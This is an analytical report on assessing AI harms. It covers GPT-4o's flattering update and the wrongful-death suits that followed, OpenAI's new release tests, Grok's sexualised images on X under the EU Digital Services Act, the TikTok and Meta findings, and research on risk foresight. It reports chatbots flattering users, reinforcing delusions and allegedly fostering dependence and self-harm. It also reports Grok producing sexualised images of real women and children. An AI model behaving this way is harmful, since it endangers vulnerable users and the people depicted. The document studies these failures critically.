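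Suppose 10,000 people try a new model, and 20 of them are becoming convinced that strangers are following them. Only five of the 20 gave the old model a thumbs-up when it expressed doubt, but 18 give one to the new model, which agrees with them. The harm to these people then appears in the results as 13 more satisfied users. A larger trial would only increase statistical confidence in this misleading result. Usage figures can mislead in the same way, since someone who drops their friends for a chatbot will probably spend more time with it.

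The trial was also too similar to the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to judge whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in such a trial.

In its first account, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let people choose among several personalities. Long-term ratings should reveal harm to people who later regret what the chatbot encouraged them to do, but they are less likely to reveal harm to someone who stays deluded and content for months. Offering a choice respects the many adults who want a warm companion and come to no harm, but the people most at risk may well choose the most agreeable personality.

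In its second account, OpenAI also acknowledges that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which the company had seen less of a year earlier. Based on the system card, OpenAI appears to have noticed the early signs. But people can find a new main use for a general-purpose model after its assessors have finished, and OpenAI had not adequately adapted its tests to this one.

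### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Çelebi (2025) in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
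|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that could change materially. It has to accept some false alarms to detect enough of the real cases, and because the signs are so rare, even a small error rate can distort the estimates. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would produce about 400,000 false cases, not far short of the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. The system will also miss people who do not write about their condition.

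Even accurate figures would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic for other reasons, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. The estimates also date from when a newer model, GPT-5, was ChatGPT's default, so they provide little evidence about GPT-4o. But they do show that a developer with this many users should expect such conversations every day and test for them before release.

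### The lawsuits

*Raine v. OpenAI* was the case that drew public attention to the issue. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, took his own life on 11 April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. The flattering update cannot have contributed, because he died two weeks before its release. When OpenAI withdrew the update, it restored an earlier version of the model that the Raines blame.

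In its reply to the court that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Raine had been suicidal before he began using the chatbot, that he had broken its terms of use, and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if the court accepts all these claims, they would not settle the case. A chatbot that recommends a helpline can still do harm in other messages, and a plaintiff in California generally has to show that a product was a substantial factor in a death, not that it was the only cause.

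More families sued in November 2025. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped 12 cases, including Raine's, so that one court could manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping, and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. Five of the people whose deaths are at issue were between 16 and 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o.

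The families who asked for the grouping allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that made people dependent on it. They point to its memory of intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, its flattery and its constant availability. OpenAI had itself linked memory and humanlike conversation to emotional reliance in the system card, which may help the plaintiffs argue that the company could foresee the harm. OpenAI can reply that it had described a mild and uncertain effect, much less serious than a death.

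Other claims concern delusions and violence. One federal case involves Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause the case in favor of a related one in state court. That month, a woman sued over a man who she says stalked her after GPT-4o fed his delusions. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the court ordered OpenAI to keep his account closed and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation.

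OpenAI has also asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument is stronger for a particular crime than for the general risk, because OpenAI could predict that some users would be dangerous or unwell but could hardly have predicted which user would become violent.

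OpenAI continued to face new lawsuits in 2026. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) covers a Canadian case filed in June, and Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit brought by a man with bipolar disorder. Florida sued in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also accuse the company of testing its models too little and using flattery to keep people engaged. The eight states share the same lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common, so the complaints should not be counted as independent investigations.

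One of the newest private cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide after talking with ChatGPT about philosophy. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, his father says these conversations convinced his son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia", the ancient Greek idea of a good life, and "flourishing" in three sessions. If he is right about the conversations' effect, a test that looks only for explicit talk of self-harm could have missed much of the danger.

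The coordinated group had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The rulings described here determine where and how cases proceed, or impose temporary measures, but none decides whether ChatGPT caused a death or a delusion.

### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

OpenAI carried out some of the research it had called for in the system card. In March 2025, a month before the update, it published two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT with the MIT Media Lab. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, lists them as background reading. One of the studies was a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, some by text and some by voice. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it.

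The trial cannot establish that heavy use made people lonely. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type or talk, but participants decided how long to spend, and lonely people may have spent longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. It was too small to provide evidence about psychosis. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users show signs of it in a given week, which would be fewer than one of the trial's participants.

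Evidence on delusions is mostly individual stories. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses a *Rolling Stone* article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Its author thinks the April update made the problem much worse, but notes that it had started earlier and wants to know how often it happens. Such stories can show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion, but not whether the person would have recovered sooner without the chatbot.

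OpenAI could probably learn more from its own records. It gave the flattering model to its users within two days and began withdrawing it on the fifth. If signs of delusion or attachment became more frequent during those days and then declined, that would be good evidence that the model's behaviour contributed to them. The user trial before launch allows another comparison, between people who had the new model and people who kept the old one, although the trial was small. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a comparison. These comparisons would show short-term effects at most, whereas the families describe relationships that developed over a longer period.

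In individual cases, courts will at least have the chat logs, which record what the chatbot wrote to a person. That is far more than anyone could reconstruct about the influence of a Facebook post in Myanmar. Judges and juries will still have to decide what the person would have done without the chatbot, the same difficulty the French court faced with the dismissed workers at Gebze.

### What OpenAI changed in its release tests

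After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a launch even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial looked good. The second change addresses the decision that went wrong in April, but its value depends on whether managers will delay a popular model because a few colleagues feel uneasy.

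OpenAI took longer to create tests for emotional reliance. When it launched the August 2025 version of GPT-5's default model, a year after the system card had raised the issue, it still had no such test, nor one for delusions, psychosis or mania. It created both for an update on 3 October and then ran them on the older version as well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the results, alongside those of its existing tests on self-harm.

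| Share of responses that passed | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new test) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new test) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Users who express an intent to harm themselves | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The new tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built them around cases its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low, and a different model might have scored higher on those cases without being better overall. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to train the model and measure its progress, and another AI model graded the answers. The thumbs-up ratings had a similar problem, although the guides, which outside clinicians reviewed, describe good care much better than a user's approval does.

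A comparison by psychiatrists and psychologists is more convincing. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations and found that the new GPT-5 model gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o on severe mental health symptoms, 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance and 52 per cent fewer on suicide and self-harm. These are real gains, but roughly half or more of the undesirable responses remained in these deliberately hard cases. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so some of the remaining failures may be matters of professional opinion.

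OpenAI also began to change which model handles a conversation. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system may switch to a more careful model when a message touches on a sensitive or emotional topic. This can protect people even when a release test has missed something, but only if the system recognises the message as sensitive, which it might not do with a discussion of Greek philosophy.

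OpenAI estimates that the October update cut responses that fell short of its standards in everyday use by 65 per cent for mental health and by about 80 per cent for emotional reliance. It has said that it will include tests for both in its standard checks on future models. These figures all measure the model's responses. To find out whether users are better off, OpenAI would have to follow some of them over time, with their consent, and ask how they are sleeping, whom they spend time with and whether they have needed help.

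## Grok on X and risk assessment under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the social network X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that none of X's first three annual reports assessed the platform's own chatbot, Grok, as a risk. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, which then spread on X.

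### What the law requires of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X had about 94 million in 2025.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess four kinds of "systemic risk": the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children or people's well-being. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, notes that the duty covers a platform's "related systems, including algorithmic systems", and the ways people use the service. A platform therefore can't argue, as TotalEnergies did about its customers' emissions, that a harm falls outside the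 assessment because users cause it.

The company must repeat the assessment at least once a year. It must also carry one out before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The second duty is closer to an impact assessment in the original sense, because the company can still change or cancel the launch.

Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Under Article 42, the company sends its assessment to the regulators and later publishes a version of it, along with a report by an outside auditor. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did under the old system, but the audits are not always lenient. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the auditor FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors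 for the second year running. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

### What people did with Grok

Grok's developer, xAI, bought X in March 2025. Users of X could talk to the chatbot privately or mention its account, @grok, in a post to get a public reply. Around the end of 2025, many users had Grok alter photos of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed or in sexual positions. An ordinary undressing app gives the image only to the user who requested it, whereas the @grok account posted it publicly on X.

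Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images Grok produced at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. The group estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could have made it about a fifth too high or too low. The researchers also had to judge ages from pictures, and some of the images they counted may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, so 23,000 is not a reliable minimum.

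In a separate, lower estimate by The New York Times, at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day.

According to Yaşar, X at first only warned users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. As the criticism grew, the company admitted to "lapses in safeguards". By 14 January it had announced changes to stop the @grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, but none to the chatbot or the underlying model. For months, Grok had also had a "spicy mode" that reportedly let paying subscribers generate sexually explicit images.

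### The Commission's investigation

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building the Grok chatbot into its platform, and whether it assessed functions with a critical impact on its risks before launching them and sent the Commission a report (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also widened an older investigation into how X recommends posts, partly because X had moved to a recommendation system based on Grok (The Brussels Times, *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*).

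The Commission was still investigating X at the start of December 2026. It can impose temporary measures or accept commitments from X before it reaches a decision, as Bellissens (2026) notes in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025. It accepted X's proposed remedies in that case in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

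More than ten months after the investigation began, the public does not know whether X assessed Grok before launch. In its third annual report, X (2025) states that all its products go through safety checks before release, and that it has a process for assessing functions likely to have a critical impact. If X applied this process to Grok's image tools, the assessors either failed to foresee the harm or foresaw it and did not prevent it; otherwise, X failed earlier, when it decided what to assess.

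### Who decides what the assessment covers

X's duty to assess Grok depends partly on whether the chatbot is part of X's service or one of its "related systems", a term the law does not define. Yaşar, writing before the investigation opened, thinks Grok may well qualify. Users can open it from a tab in X and post its images directly, and when xAI bought X, Elon Musk, who controls both, called their futures "intertwined". She also gives the opposing argument that lawmakers wrote the DSA mainly with platforms that host other people's content in mind, and that a platform that generates content itself does not fit easily into the law.

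Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which comes in three variants. She concluded that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. This conclusion is hard to dispute for the @grok account, which posts on X much as any user does, but less obvious for Grok's separate website and app.

Her count of three reports without Grok is slightly unfair to X. The company carried out the first assessment in 2023, and xAI released Grok only in November of that year. By the third report, which covers the year to June 2025, Grok was part of X and the two companies had merged.

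Scott and Jahangir found that X's latest report, from 2026, acknowledges that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but describes this mostly as a risk from images that people make elsewhere. X wrote the report after it had admitted to lapses in Grok's safeguards and while the Commission was investigating them. By contrast, Google's 2026 assessments added risks concerning chatbots and suicide, and unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots.

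A company has reasons to keep an embarrassing product out of its assessment. Regulators, journalists and claimants read the published version, and a company that names a risk must then act on it. Yves Rocher likewise left its subsidiaries out of its risk map. The DSA limits what a platform can leave out by listing the kinds of harm that every platform must consider, but the platform still decides first which of its systems might cause them, because a large platform has far too many features for a regulator to list in advance. The Commission could at least define "related system" in its decision on X, as Vergnolle recommends, so that platforms cannot exclude a chatbot their users can reach from the same screen.

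### How X rated the risk of child abuse material

X assessed the spread of child sexual abuse material, though not Grok's part in it. In one report, quoted by Vergnolle, X called such material a "highly adversarial area" but classified it as a "low risk item". The rating describes the risk that remains after X accounts for its own safeguards.

X arrives at such a rating by scoring how probable and how severe a harm would be without safeguards, then multiplying the result by a score for the strength of its safeguards. Suppose a harm initially scores 20 out of 25, and the company believes its safeguards remove three-quarters of the risk. The remaining score is 5, which might count as low. If the safeguards work well on images that users upload but remove only a quarter of the risk from a built-in image generator, the remaining score is 15. The company would still arrive at 5 if it overlooked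 the generator.

X also estimates the probability of a harm from the posts it has removed and the accounts it has suspended, but a new feature has no such history. The method could even make a harm look less probable when enforcement is poor, because a platform that dismissed half its moderators would probably remove fewer posts. Outsiders cannot easily check the calculation, since many of the figures are missing from the published report.

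The safeguards that X describes mainly deal with content already on the platform. X states that it enforces its rules in the same way whether or not AI made an image. That is sensible for uploads, but a company that also runs the generator can stop it from making the image at all. X had also connected its systems to StopNCII, a service that compares digital fingerprints to help platforms recognise intimate images that victims have reported. This offers little protection against an image that Grok has just created.

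According to Vergnolle, X interprets the protection of minors narrowly, mostly as checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. But a child who has never used X can still appear in an altered photo. She also cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A more accurate risk rating might therefore have achieved little unless xAI had also hired more staff.

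### Was the harm foreseeable?

People had been using AI to make fake nude images of others for more than six years. DeepNude, an app that made them from photos of women, appeared in June 2019, and its maker withdrew it within days. In September 2023 Spanish police investigated boys in the town of Almendralejo who had used a similar app on photos of more than 20 local girls. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, which temporarily blocked searches for her name. That August, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that made fake nudes, which had received 200 million visits in six months.

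A warning about Grok also came in May 2025, when the technology site 404 Media reported that the chatbot was responding to requests on X to undress women in photos by showing them in underwear or swimwear. That month falls within the period that X's third report covers.

In that report, X stated that new AI models had made illegal AI-generated content more likely, and that such content "may then be disseminated on our Platform". X had identified a harm close to the one that occurred, but it treated the source as external.

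X could not have predicted from these cases how many images people would make, and it may have believed that Grok's safeguards would hold. But with tens of millions of users, it could be almost certain that some would try to make them. Before launch, staff could have tested whether Grok refused such requests, using photos of adults who had agreed to take part. Developers of general-purpose AI can often say with some justification that they did not know how people would use a model, but that argument is very weak in this case.

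### TikTok's recommendations

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings against TikTok, which had included the disputed risk in its risk assessment. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns the app's main feed, which recommends more of whatever a user has responded to. Someone who watches a few videos about dieting or sadness may see a long series of them. The investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because they think the harm comes from repetition.

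In its 2025 assessment, TikTok called repetitive videos "Concentrated Content" and acknowledged that they could affect people's well-being. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok grouped these videos with other risks, such as excessive use and dangerous challenges, and rated the category as a whole. It rated the risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

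TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition spaces out videos that its rules allow, so the number of removals does not show whether a teenager still sees ten permitted videos about weight loss in a row. TikTok also counted how many people used its controls, but did not show whether the controls worked.

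Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that Commission staff tried to measure the effect themselves by obtaining internal documents and analysing about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and other experts. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Commission keeps its exact methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for the tests, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

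TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company said it had a strong record of protecting its users and gave them direct control over what they see. It can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides.

TikTok may already have better evidence than either side has published. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that the company had withheld from a control group, about 10 per cent of its users, design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after watching a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death does not show whether the changes would have helped him. But if TikTok chose the group at random, it could compare these users with the rest and learn whether its safeguards work, which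 hardly any of the other companies discussed here could do. The comparison would not settle whether TikTok should have withheld a safety measure from teenagers.

### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed on 3 December. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), users in the EU saw millions of scam advertisements, billions of times in total. Many used AI-generated or manipulated material to suggest that a public figure had made money from an investment. People who clicked typically reached a fraudulent page that might ask for their payment details.

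Meta had identified this risk in its first four annual assessments, and the risk remained largely unchanged throughout. The Commission thinks the company failed to learn from experience. It says Meta did too little to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam advertisements, and did not give users adequate tools for reporting them. It also says that in the assessments Meta did not properly judge how severe and probable the risk was or examine the scammers' usual tactics.

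Meta "firmly" rejected the findings in a statement to the Associated Press, quoted in ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company said it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year. It also checks advertisers' identities and uses AI to detect impersonation.

Those large numbers do not show how many scams remained, and Facebook's figures on hate speech in Myanmar had the same weakness. The risk may have stayed the same because Meta's measures were ineffective, or because they worked but scammers adapted just as fast, in which case users would have been worse off without them. To find out which, Meta could estimate each year what share of the advertisements people see are scams. Even if its measures did some good, Meta should have tried stronger ones after four reports with the same problem.

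### Left out, rated too low, or not reduced

If the Commission and Vergnolle are right, the companies failed at different points.

| Harm | What the company's reports contained | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images from Grok | No assessment of Grok | X left the source of the harm out of scope |
| Child abuse material on X | A "low" rating | X rated the risk too low |
| Repetitive videos on TikTok | A "medium" rating after safeguards | TikTok used evidence that did not fit the risk |
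| Scam advertisements at Meta | The same risk in four reports | Meta did not reduce it |

An omission is the easiest of these failures to detect, because anyone who knows the platform can see that the report leaves out a major feature. It is also the most damaging, because nobody rates the omitted feature's risks or plans safeguards against them. A regulator can fix it by specifying which systems the company must cover.

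A low rating is harder to challenge than an omission, because the company can point to a completed assessment and a critic needs independent data to show that the rating is wrong. The consequences may be almost as bad, because managers have little reason to spend money on a low risk. Regulators have begun to demand better evidence. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a post by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes how the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not examined whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products. The Commission also called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence of how many of these children use its services.

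Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements but did not reduce it. It makes most of its money from advertising, and checking every advertiser more carefully would take time and lose it customers. In such cases, a regulator needs to measure the harm over time and make ignoring the harm more expensive than reducing it. The Commission can do both, although its investigation of Meta began in April 2024 and had produced only preliminary findings on scams by December 2026.

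### A ban that does not depend on self-assessment

The EU also regulates undressing tools more directly, through a ban in its AI Act that has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A company can't escape it by leaving a chatbot out of a report or by rating the risk as low. The authorities only have to show that a system falls under the ban, not that an assessment was careless.

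Vergnolle doubts that adding new rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The DSA already required X to deal with illegal images, and she sees little hope for action on more disputed harms if the Commission cannot act effectively against child abuse material. She is right that a ban needs enforcement too, but authorities can判断 more easily whether a company has broken a ban than whether its risk assessment was diligent, and developers know before launch what they may not release. The hardest cases will probably involve general-purpose image models whose safeguards stop most, but not all, requests for illegal images.

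In September 2026 the Commission proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on signals such as viewing time when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

Legislators can write a rule like this only once they know which conduct to prohibit. The ban on nudification apps took effect more than seven years after DeepNude appeared.

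## Tests of whether people and tools can list AI harms in advance

A careful assessor could have foreseen the fake nude images that people made with Grok, but single cases can't show how often assessors foresee harms. Some researchers have therefore compared lists of risks with records of harm, or tested tools meant to produce better lists.

### Developers' lists and recorded incidents

Developers share AI models on the website Hugging Face and can describe each one in a short document called a model card. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) draws on the 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. About 14 per cent had a section on risks, but most of these still contained the unfilled template. Only 9,668 cards, or 2 per cent, named any risk, and many developers had copied the text from another card.

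The researchers used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risks and sort them into seven categories. They compared the results with the AI Incident Database and the MIT Risk Repository. The database, in which volunteers edit and group news reports of harm from AI, held 869 incidents at the time. The repository lists 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, mostly by researchers.

| Share of all entries | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
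|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44 per cent of mentions, against 27 per cent of incidents) and technical failures (37 per cent against 24 per cent). They can find both by testing a model. They largely overlooked what other people might do with it, especially fraud. The model card for one video generator listed the risk as "outputs realistic faces". This is accurate but would not help anyone foresee the deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

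The comparison measures what developers emphasise, which is not quite the same as what they foresee. The incidents involve search engines and warehouse robots as well as the kinds of model on Hugging Face, and someone who shares a small model for sorting text has little reason to discuss fraud. Many of the incidents also happened before the cards were written, so the cards were not predictions of them. The omissions are harder to excuse in those cases, because developers could have read about the incidents.

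### Warnings to investors

Company filings can be used to check whether companies disclosed a type of risk before a related incident. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must regularly publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, found 1,901 AI incidents for which a company involved had made filings both before and after. They sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, then checked whether the company had disclosed the matching type before each incident.

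Company filings had disclosed the type of risk beforehand for 45 per cent of incidents. In half of all cases, the filings omitted it both before and after the incident. They covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed the first type of risk but not the second.

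Even 45 per cent is a generous estimate, because a filing counts as a success if it mentions the right type of harm, and nearly half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. To see how much could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents in the same year. After the shuffle, the filings covered 54 per cent of system failures in advance, compared with 62 per cent in the real data. Much of the apparent foresight therefore came from companies that disclosed many risks, whichever incidents followed.

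The filings may also understate what companies foresaw, because a company can expect a harm to the public and decide it will not matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues think this explains much of the gap. The share of incidents that the filings missed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But the researchers did not count the disclosed risks that never led to an incident, so a company could improve its result by listing every possible risk.

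### What developers report at release

Naming a harm is of limited use if nobody then measures it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It scored each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a detailed evaluation) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of people who label data.

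Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The gap is partly due to how the two groups are scored, since a researcher who publishes a study of bias will naturally describe how she measured it, while a developer scores zero for every subject it leaves out. The trend among developers is more informative. Their average for reports at release fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022, a figure based on only four models, to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 0.66 in the next quarter. Reporting on environmental impact fell furthest, from 2.25 to 0.18 over the whole period. Developers had shown that they could report it, so ignorance cannot explain the decline. One interviewee said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad".

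Like the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, these scores cover only what developers published. The seven subjects also leave out harms that depend on how people use a model. OpenAI's early mention of emotional reliance on GPT-4o would have earned no points, and a developer could have received full marks without testing for flattery.

### Tools that suggest harms

Language models can now help teams think of harms. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts with a grid of the people a planned system might affect and the errors it might make. Each combination becomes an unfinished story. In one, the reader imagines being a job applicant whom the system wrongly judges unqualified, and explains how this might harm them.

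The researchers tried this on five planned systems, for hiring, lending, diagnosis, content moderation and checking employees' messages. The language model GPT-3 and 98 online workers completed the stories and produced 4,113 examples, only 7 per cent of which were nonsense or not harms. For hiring, the workers and GPT-3 each named about 11 kinds of harm per affected group, and their combined list had nearly 14. Some gain was inevitable because the combined list drew on twice as many answers. Nine specialists who reviewed the examples found some they thought they would have missed, though they noted that someone would have to read them all. Each of the five systems made a yes-or-no decision, like Amsterdam's welfare model, so its possible errors were easier to list than a chatbot's.

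*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool for use while writing instructions for a language model. It shows news reports of related incidents and suggests possible uses, the people each use might affect, and how those people might be harmed. The researchers tested it on 42 Google employees, who first spent ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser unaided. They then practised on another system with the full tool, a simpler version of it, or a written guide based on existing advice, before listing the harms of an article summariser, again unaided.

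In the final task, people who had used the full tool listed 2.4 more harms than at the start, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3 more. The guide made almost no difference. People did this task without the tool, so the increase is good evidence that the tool had taught them to write longer lists. Many also said that they had begun to think about particular users instead of technical faults.

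It is less clear whether the longer lists were more useful. Seven raters judged how likely and severe the harms were, and the average ratings did not change. This is only weak evidence that the extra harms were as serious as the rest, because the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. If experts disagree this much about which harms are likely, their ratings cannot replace checking the listed harms against what happens.

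*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) uses past incidents, rather than imagination, to suggest how a planned product might cause harm. Its dataset contains 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. The system compares the planned product with each incident on eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. Each matching feature adds points, with the type of technology adding the most, and similar wording in the two descriptions also adds points. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents and scenarios of how something similar might happen again. For a digital wallet, the system suggested a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations.

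The language model GPT-4o chose the system's suggestions over those of a simple text search in 86 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train the system, so the result partly shows that the system had learned to match GPT-4o's ratings. But a human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 43 of 50 comparisons. In a separate study, 21 people with AI experience rated their own plans for assessing risk more highly after using RiskLens. The study had no control group, and people may rate a second attempt more highly even without the tool.

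The researchers also tested the system on products from a later period, and GPT-4o preferred its suggestions 85 per cent of the time. This still tested only relevance, because nobody checked whether the products later caused the suggested harms. Researchers could use the data for a rough check by taking the products collected up to October 2024, ranking only the incidents known by then, and seeing which products appear in the 1,688 incidents added since. Most small products would never appear in the news, but a few hundred well-known ones might be enough.

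Other methods have the same gap. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people and judged the quality of their assessments by criteria such as how plausible and unusual the ideas were. AI help improved the teams' assessments of a companion chatbot but not of a system for allocating donor kidneys, where specialist knowledge matters more. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* describes training language models on news coverage and judging the harms they suggest partly by relevance and plausibility. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) developed a method from 774 real cases but left out deliberate misuse, the category that developers on Hugging Face neglected most.

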